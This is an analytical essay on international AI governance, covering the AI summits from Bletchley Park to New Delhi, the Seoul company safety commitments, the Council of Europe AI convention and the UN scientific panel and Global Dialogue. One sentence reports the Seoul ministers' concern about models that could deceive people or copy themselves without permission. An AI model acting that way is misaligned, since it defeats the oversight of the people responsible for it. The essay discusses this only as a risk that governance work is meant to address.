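No government appears to have announced a separate conference in the two weeks after the Review Conference. Waiting has some advantages for treaty supporters, because the GGE will spend two years improving a text that supporters could take elsewhere if the GGE fails. The threat to leave could also help them in Geneva if Russia and the United States believe it, though both have less reason to believe it each time the supporters accept another renewal.

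## AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Unlike the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the AI summits have no written mandate, settled membership or decision rule. A government offers to host, decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and circulates a statement for its guests to sign. The series has grown quickly, from 28 countries at the first summit to 90 that endorsed the fourth summit's declaration, but no government has proposed using it to negotiate a treaty.

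| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–21 February 2026 |
| Main subject | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | AI in the public interest | Access, development and investment |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for rural development |
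| Notable non-signatories | Russia | China, Russia | United States, Britain, Russia | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |
| Company promises | Access for government testers | Published safety frameworks | Seoul frameworks fell due | Data on AI use, tests in more languages |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both the United States and China as participants. The participants agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific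 understanding of the risks and to develop domestic safety policies, though each country could take its own approach. The only date in the declaration is 2024, when the participants hoped to meet again.

The summit also had some practical results. The British government told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the science of AI risk, and that Britain had launched an AI Safety Institute to test models. Four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

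South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, which produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, shows China on neither list of signatories. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China signed again in Paris.

The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley participants. They described models that could help terrorists make biological weapons, or that could deceive people and copy themselves without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This plan was the closest the summits have come to preparing a rule. The Paris statement includes no such proposals and doesn't mention the thresholds.

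### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

France invited more people and covered more subjects. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants came from over 100 countries and discussed jobs, energy, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries. The founders of a new platform for public-interest AI promised to support shared data, computing power and training. The signatories praised the first two summits for their work on safety, but for their own future work they mentioned only the transparency of AI systems and AI's effect on reliable information.

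China, India and most of the European Union signed the summit's statement. The United States and Britain did not, and they gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and he warned other governments against tightening the rules on American technology companies. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a more serious treatment of national security.

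The British explanation looks weaker given that Britain signed an even vaguer text a year later. The American position is easier to understand, because the New Delhi declaration endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty, which the Trump administration could accept without changing any policy.

### What the New Delhi Declaration asks

India wanted to move the conversation towards "demonstrable impact", according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American policy institute. More than 20 heads of state attended the summit. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, most of whom presumably came for the public exhibition. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment boost at $200 billion. India's technology minister claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according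 to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

The declaration asks almost nothing of the governments that endorsed it. In the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they "take note of" or "recognize" a series of voluntary projects:

- a charter on spreading access to AI resources
- a collection of successful AI applications for other countries to copy
- a shared library of tools and tests for trustworthy AI
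- a network of scientific institutions
- a platform for sharing ways to widen access to AI
- guidance on retraining workers and on energy-efficient systems

They do not promise to join, pay for or report on any of these projects. Their strongest promises are to work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity and to remain committed to "shared aspirations". The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

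The signatories include Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States. It is unusual for these six governments to endorse the same text, and it was possible because the text would not constrain any of them. The number of endorsements kept rising after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations when India released the declaration, and the official list now has 90 countries and two organisations. Endorsement is also a poor guide to involvement in the summit. China endorsed the declaration, but one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* saw almost no Chinese participation.

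### How the subject changed

The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes the series as moving from safety to action to impact, words that also appear in the names of the British, French and Indian summits.

Much of this follows from letting the host choose the agenda. Britain had expertise in AI safety and wanted to lead on it. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), India has a large technology industry that automation could threaten, and it wanted to attract business and reduce its dependence on American and Chinese systems. The later summits also included more developing countries, which tend to care more about access to AI than about rules for it. An organiser who invites ninety countries and keeps the agenda on frontier safety will have trouble getting many of them to attend.

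The wider agenda has merit for those countries. The Global Network Initiative, which brought close to 50 academics and campaigners to New Delhi, found that the group of contributors had grown and that discussions of governance had become more practical. But *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports criticism that companies had captured the meeting and that civil society had been physically shut out of parts of it.

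As a result, nobody took over the unfinished work on frontier AI. After the Seoul summit, nobody was responsible for the thresholds promised there, because the French government had not written that promise and had its own programme to run.

### What became of the Seoul company commitments

The most concrete product of any of the summits was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers agreed to in Seoul and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to present their safety frameworks by the Paris summit.

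By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledge had published a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, names six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Inflection from the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the pledge can account for at most nine of the twelve, which is still quite a good result for a promise with no penalty attached.

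The contents of the published frameworks are less impressive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The four companies without halting conditions had left out half of the most demanding promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was harsh for a young industry, and the researchers assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. But a company that copied all the best practices among its rivals would have scored 51%, so immature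 science only partly explains the low scores. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without giving a clear reason.

Anthropic's previous policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind, which would be bad for safety. It kept its existing protections and added regular reports on overall risk.

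Even someone who accepts that reasoning may find it hard to reconcile with what Anthropic agreed to in Seoul. No summit body was responsible for deciding whether the change broke the promise. Anthropic's argument is also a fairly good argument for binding rules, because a company that will hold back only if its rivals do needs some assurance that they will, and a voluntary pledge provides very little.

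Lawmakers have since made the summits' non-binding commitments partly enforceable. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The summits had spread the idea of a safety framework, which made it easier for legislators to require one. This is probably the best evidence that a non-binding summit can matter. But it required legislatures that were willing to act, and the EU and California rules do not reach a Chinese developer that sells in neither market.

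### The network of safety institutes

The leaders in Seoul also said they aimed to link their national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They listed possible steps, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing tests together, all "where appropriate". The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

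The members have run joint tests of AI models, including agents, which carry out tasks on their own. These tests are useful because governments that measure a danger differently will struggle to agree on a limit. But the network gives its members no power to demand a model from a company or to stop its release.

The network also changed with the politics of its members. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of the three new names contains the word "safety". The testing continued, which suggests that technical cooperation can survive a political change that would have blocked a declaration on the same subject.

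China is not a member, which limits what the network can offer the summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that relying too heavily on the network could discourage China from taking part in the summits.

### Proposals to reform the series

That memo, from the University of Oxford's Martin School, is the most detailed plan for fixing the summits. Its many contributors included researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Google DeepMind, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation. The memo proposes dividing each summit into two tracks.

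Track 1 would cover governance of the most advanced AI. The memo suggested fifteen countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union as possible members, chosen for their AI capabilities, expertise or regulation. Leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public. The host would set its agenda.

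The other proposals were meant to stop each summit from starting afresh:

- A small core staff would stay on from one summit to the next, alongside people appointed by the host.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, an arrangement known as a troika.
- Hosting would rotate between regions, with Track 1 countries bidding for their region's turn two years in advance.
- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

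Velasco, Schuler and colleagues returned to the subject in July 2026 in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. By then, hosts had been announced through 2028, which gave governments more notice, but the series still depended on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat. The paper again argued for two tracks and a more durable staff, so that a growing public event would not crowd out work on frontier AI.

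A permanent staff would have been very useful in 2025, when it could have asked what had happened to the thresholds and which companies had missed their deadline. But a secretariat can only remind governments of what they promised. Track 1 would still issue political declarations unless its members gave it a mandate to negotiate, which the memo does not propose.

The two-track plan also depends on the United States wanting to discuss frontier safety in a group that includes China. Recent evidence is not encouraging. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement and, as Chatham House notes, did not back the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that began at Bletchley Park. Countries confined to Track 2 might also object, because only Track 1 members could host summits and run the committee that steered the series. Many governments made a similar complaint in 1955,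 when eight states tried to finish the nuclear agency's statute by themselves.

Chatham House, writing during the New Delhi summit, doubted that the main event could be rescued. It thought there were too many participants with too many agendas, and expected policy solutions to come from smaller meetings of experts or regional groups. States such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could then bring tested ideas to a large gathering. The institute calls this approach "splintering to scale".

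I hesitate to call this an alternative to the Oxford plan, because both start with a small group and keep the large summit.

Oxford's small group would include the two leading powers, the United States and China, from the start, so it might never agree on anything. Chatham House's group of experts could agree sooner but would then have to persuade both governments.

### The case for summits that do not bind

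Informality has helped in some respects. Velasco and colleagues credit the loose format with winning political support, because each host could shape a summit around its own interests and so put its leader's prestige behind it. Britain and South Korea organised a second meeting within six months, whereas negotiators on autonomous weapons have sometimes needed years to agree on a new mandate. Companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty, can also make promises at a summit. The memo adds that the attention strengthened safety teams inside the companies.

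Another argument is that governments speak more freely when their words aren't legally binding. At Bletchley Park, China and the United States both signed a text acknowledging catastrophic risk, which later negotiators can quote. Neither would have signed it so quickly if it had required inspections.

These arguments are good for the first two summits but weaker for New Delhi, where the text was too general to give anyone much to build on. The useful products of the series were the scientific report, the testing network and the company frameworks, each of which gave specific people a specific job. A non-binding text can do that, and the New Delhi projects may yet do it for access to AI if governments fund them, but the declaration does not oblige any government to try.

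DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN Global Dialogue to turn the New Delhi principles into enforceable standards.

### Plans for Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government had secured the funding by January 2026 and worked closely with India on the preparations, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026) by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported from New Delhi.

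The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) lists the Swiss government's two priorities as using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy and safe. The government has left the framework open enough to accommodate new developments. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme and recruit senior participants. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners will be able to discuss the issues before the summit at a series of events called Road to Geneva.

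These events resemble the interim meetings in the Oxford plan, except that they are open to many kinds of participant and have no stated requirement to review past promises. Gianotti's appointment could help with the science, since CERN is a rare example of rival countries sharing an expensive laboratory. The Swiss plans mention "potential initiatives and outcomes" but not a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one. Some middle powers hope to use the occasion to make more ambitious proposals.

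### The separate summits on military AI

The main summit series excludes military uses of AI. According to a note on the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the statement covers only civil uses, as did the earlier summits. Military uses have their own series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which covers much more than autonomous weapons, including intelligence analysis and software that advises commanders.

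The Netherlands hosted the first of these summits in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea's support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which covered human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States supported it, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

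The military series lost signatories while the civil one gained them. The change of government in Washington is surely part of the reason, but the texts also differed. The military documents became more specific about matters that armed forces care about, while the civil declarations became easier to sign. A text can therefore become more useful while losing signatories, though the 35 remaining endorsements included neither of the two countries that lead in AI.

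The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted their resolution on military AI, with Russia and North Korea voting against, and asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of governments and others. In a second resolution, in 2025, it arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. These resolutions are no more binding than the summit texts, but they gave every UN member a place in the discussion, including Russia, which the Dutch had not invited to The Hague. They also mean the discussion no longer depends on a government volunteering to host the next summit.

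## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. In 2022 it gave one of its committees a mandate to write a treaty on AI, a mandate the AI summits never had. In 2024 the Council adopted the treaty, the first binding international treaty on AI. By December 2026 it had still not entered into force.

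### From a study to a negotiation

The Council had already produced treaties on cybercrime and data protection that influenced countries outside Europe. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, created a temporary committee, CAHAI, to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI could recommend but not negotiate. In December 2020 it favoured a new framework convention over a voluntary text or changes to existing treaties. A year later it published a list of possible elements of the framework, and its mandate ended.

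The ministers replaced CAHAI with a Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) and in June 2022 told it to negotiate a binding treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which reconstructs the talks from documents and seven interviews, describes the two committees as similar in structure. The important change was therefore the mandate. Governments had agreed that the rules would be binding before they negotiated the wording, whereas the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have still not agreed on whether their rules should be binding.

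Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023, because the EU was still writing its AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them negotiating instructions in November 2022. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, an early commentary, predicted a finished text by November 2023. The committee finished in March 2024, the ministers adopted the treaty that May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

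According to the Council of Europe, all 46 of its members took part in the talks, along with the EU, five observers (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See) and six other countries: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China, India and Russia did not take part. Only the Council's members could vote, but Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The United States could influence the text without a vote because the members wanted its signature.

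Another 68 representatives of campaign groups, universities and companies contributed, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* blamed the United States for excluding campaigners. According to Hoxtell, Britain and some EU governments also pushed for confidentiality, and officials complained that leaks had complicated the talks.

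### What the treaty requires

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires the governments that join it to take measures to keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations. They must also take measures that seek to stop people using AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges. The convention then sets out general principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation.

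The more practical duties are these:

- **Risk assessment.** Governments must have measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures apply throughout a system's life and include testing before first use "where appropriate".
- **Remedies.** People must be able to complain to an authority, and must have enough information to contest a decision that relied substantially on AI.
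- **Oversight.** Each country needs at least one independent body to check that it is complying.
- **Reporting.** Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

For example, if a welfare office used an AI system to refuse someone benefits, the applicant would need enough information about the system to challenge the refusal. The conference of the parties could discuss whether governments were providing this information, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but it could not fine anyone.

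*The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a commentary from the British barristers' group Doughty Street Chambers, finds that much of the convention's language encourages and promotes rather than granting precise rights. That is a fair description of the articles on public consultation and digital skills. The duties to report and to set up an independent overseer are firmer, although each government decides much of what they mean in practice.

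### Companies, security and research

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from all other companies, but it may either apply the treaty's principles and duties to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty's explanatory report says these may include voluntary measures.

A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations so far. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls this choice a "get-out clause for the private sector". The treaty does not allow a party to ignore its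 companies, but a government that addressed every risk with a voluntary code could argue that it had complied.

Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A police force that used face recognition to find shoplifters would have to follow the treaty's rules, but an intelligence service using the same software might not have to.

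### Did wider participation weaken the duties?

Critics of the treaty often argue that Europe diluted it to please the United States. The drafts do show that it became weaker. The chair's first proposal, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covered both public and private actors and gave people a right to human review of decisions. The July 2023 version, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), had already dropped that right, and the final treaty left out several of that version's other provisions.

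| | July 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | No separate treatment | Each party chooses how to address their risks |
| Safety | Ensure adequate safety, security and robustness requirements | Promote reliability and trust, "as appropriate" |
| Notice | A right to know that one is dealing with AI, unless obvious | Seek to ensure notice, as appropriate for the context |
| Bans | Set up mechanisms for banning certain uses | Assess the need for bans |
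| Risk management | Document it and, where appropriate, publish information | Document it |
| Inequality | "Called upon" to adopt measures | "Undertakes" to adopt or maintain measures |

Only the last of these changes made a duty firmer. A later draft, Council of Europe (2023), also contained proposals to protect whistleblowers and preserve health, but neither proposal became an article of the treaty. Three of the draft's four options for national security exempted a government only if its activities complied with international law. This condition became an "understanding" in the final text. Hoxtell counts the final wording as a victory for campaigners, which seems generous given the options still under negotiation in December 2023.

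These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the decline. The chair had written many of the July articles himself, and the committee had not yet discussed them, so part of the weakening is the difference between a chair's proposal and what governments would accept. The drafting sessions were confidential, so nobody can trace every deletion to a particular country, but the interviews show who wanted the main exemptions.

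On companies, the critics are largely right. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for the public sector. Congress had not decided how to regulate private AI, and the Biden administration did not want a treaty to get ahead of it. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. EU officials wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for governments to exempt them. They lost, but the Commission did secure the requirement that each party declare its choice. (Britain is a member of the Council, so a treaty without outsiders would have faced some of the same resistance.)

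The roles were reversed on national security, which American officials wanted the convention to cover. They reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services in order to join. The EU side insisted on an exemption, because EU governments keep control of their own security and had just excluded it from the AI Act. The United States eventually accepted the exemption.

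American pressure had even less to do with the research exemption. Governments in general resisted rules on early research, and the July 2023 draft already excluded such research in similar words.

European governments also had their own reasons to accept a weaker text. Germany, France and Spain, among others, preferred wide participation to strict obligations, and they gave up little because the AI Act would bind their companies anyway. A purely European treaty would probably have been stricter on companies, but it would still have left out security, defence and most research.

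### Can a modest treaty grow stronger?

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, argued that rules on AI had to be binding yet flexible enough for countries to fit them into their own law. Supporters can point to the Council's cybercrime convention, which rests on general principles and remains relevant decades later. The AI treaty's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the conference of the parties can propose amendments. A government could also strengthen its commitment at any time by changing its declaration to cover companies. Hoxtell adds that some countries may ratify early to get a say in how the conference works.

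This is a reasonable defence of starting small, but the treaty's amendment rule makes it hard to strengthen later. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so each new member is another possible veto. Countries that joined because the duties were light would be the most likely to block stronger ones. A separate protocol would be more promising, since it could bind only the countries that chose to join it.

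New members may also be harder to find than supporters suggest. A country outside the Council that took no part in the drafting can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite it, although Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to any state. Any party can leave on about three months' notice.

### Signatures without ratifications

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May, during a meeting of ministers in Chișinău. Even if four more signatories had ratified before the end of October, the treaty could not have entered into force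 before February 2027.

The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. None of its 27 countries has signed separately. The missing ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the fifteen Council members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States.

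The United States signed the convention on the first day but has not ratified it. Hoxtell considered ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who had rescinded the executive order on AI that matched much of the American negotiating position. China has not signed and would need an invitation to join.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian business news report, gives the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. He calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far serves mostly to express support for an idea. A government gets credit as soon as it signs. Ratifying takes parliamentary time and would help set up a conference that might gradually narrow the government's freedom to regulate, perhaps while its competitors stayed out of the treaty. The EU had less to worry about because it already had the AI Act.

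That explains the EU's lead well. It also raises doubt about the negotiators' decision to soften the treaty, which they made partly to attract more members. After two years, the treaty had one member. The landmine treaty required its members to destroy weapons and needed forty ratifications, yet it entered into force about fifteen months after it opened for signature.

### Why the treaty does not limit frontier AI

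The treaty's research exemption would normally apply to a model that a company has trained but not yet made available for use. If the company tested the model in a way that could harm people's rights, the treaty would cover the test, but the government could still choose what to do about it because the company is not a public authority. A model built for the armed forces would be outside the treaty whatever the risk.

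The treaty also does not limit AI development. It sets no ceiling on computing power and no level of capability at which a company must stop, and it creates no international inspectors. Governments must assess whether to ban certain *uses* of AI, but they need not restrict how powerful a model may become. The committee's task was to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so omitting such limits is hardly a failure on the treaty's own terms. Developers that sell models in the EU face binding rules under the AI Act, which apply whether or not the treaty takes effect.

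One clause still applies to frontier research despite the convention's research exemption. It requires parties to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. A government could use it to warn other parties about a dangerous model before release. But the United States and China would have no duty under the treaty to pass on such a warning unless they joined.

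## The United Nations dialogue on AI and the Bridgetown summit

Fewer than sixty governments negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty, and they knew from the start that it would be binding. The United Nations, by contrast, has opened its discussions on AI to all 193 of its members without asking anyone to write rules.

### From the compact to the resolution

In 2023 an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to govern AI together. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. In it, governments decided to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance.

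Governments still had to settle what the two bodies would do. Officials consulted them in January and February 2025 and set out their ideas in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Several months of negotiation in New York followed, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote, so no government had to record its opposition.

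American officials spoke against the project at a Security Council debate on 24 September, a day before the Dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

### What the Panel and the Dialogue may decide

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel summarises existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may assess how quickly a risk is growing but not tell governments to adopt a particular limit. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand data or models from companies.

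The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners compare their approaches. It has no power to adopt rules. Its co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary of the discussion. Like the Panel, the Dialogue may not cover military AI and must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

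The resolution does leave room for something stronger. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. They will fall far short of rules, but they are the only text in the process that governments have to agree on.

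The UN wants the Panel to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is for environmental policy, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). The comparison makes the AI process look a little stronger than it is. Neither panel tells governments what to do, but the climate panel's readers include governments that negotiate regularly under a climate treaty, while the AI panel reports to a two-day discussion.

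### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part, and the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, welcomed nearly 4,000 people, according to an automatic transcript (the UN's *Setting the Scene*). The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). The co-chairs' summary reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*).

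The summary is the best source because the meeting's organizers issued it afterwards. The figure of 193 is the UN's entire membership, but about thirty members evidently sent no delegation. The higher attendance counts may include people who registered but did not attend.

Even 163 countries is far more than had endorsed any of the AI summit declarations. But a meeting that large leaves little time for bargaining. Most governments had three minutes each before the microphone switched off automatically. At that rate, one statement from each of the 163 delegations would take more than eight hours.

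The Panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the scientific report that began at Bletchley Park, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. According to Brookings, the report found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, and that reliable ways of controlling them were not keeping up. The co-chairs recommended no policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, but the presentation ended with an appeal to the delegates to "please act".

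Delegates did not agree on what to do first. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). So even if the Assembly offered governments a negotiation, a majority might not choose frontier AI as its subject.

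The co-chairs' summary reflects those priorities. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", set out in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can help development if governments weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
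- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these concerns a limit on frontier models. They are also the co-chairs' observations, so they commit no government to anything.

### How the United States and China took part

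The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Brookings describes this as working-level participation. According to Richardson's notes on her speech in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), Strickland argued for widespread, responsible adoption of AI and for policies that favour its development. She wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand the technology better than governments do.

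China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about closing the AI gaps between countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). China also took part through a joint statement with the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries. Uruguay read the statement, which called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for technology transfer, voluntary funding and permanent support for capacity-building. This position suits China because it wins support from developing countries and would place no limit on Chinese developers.

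Both powers were also building groups of their own, so they had less need to make the UN's forum work. In June, 34 other nations had signed an American statement on AI opportunities at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue, had just joined that initiative. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts at a Brookings discussion noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered more show than commitment.

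### Were 111 countries really new to the debate?

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

Guterres's claim is hard to accept literally. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which leaves only about 103 other UN members, and UN members adopted a resolution on AI in 2024. The claim can be true only if Guterres did not count signing a text as taking part in a discussion. A speaker in another UN transcript cited a more careful estimate from the Panel, that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance.

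Whatever the exact numbers, many governments had only ever received AI declarations that others had drafted. In Geneva they could at least speak before anyone drafted one.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

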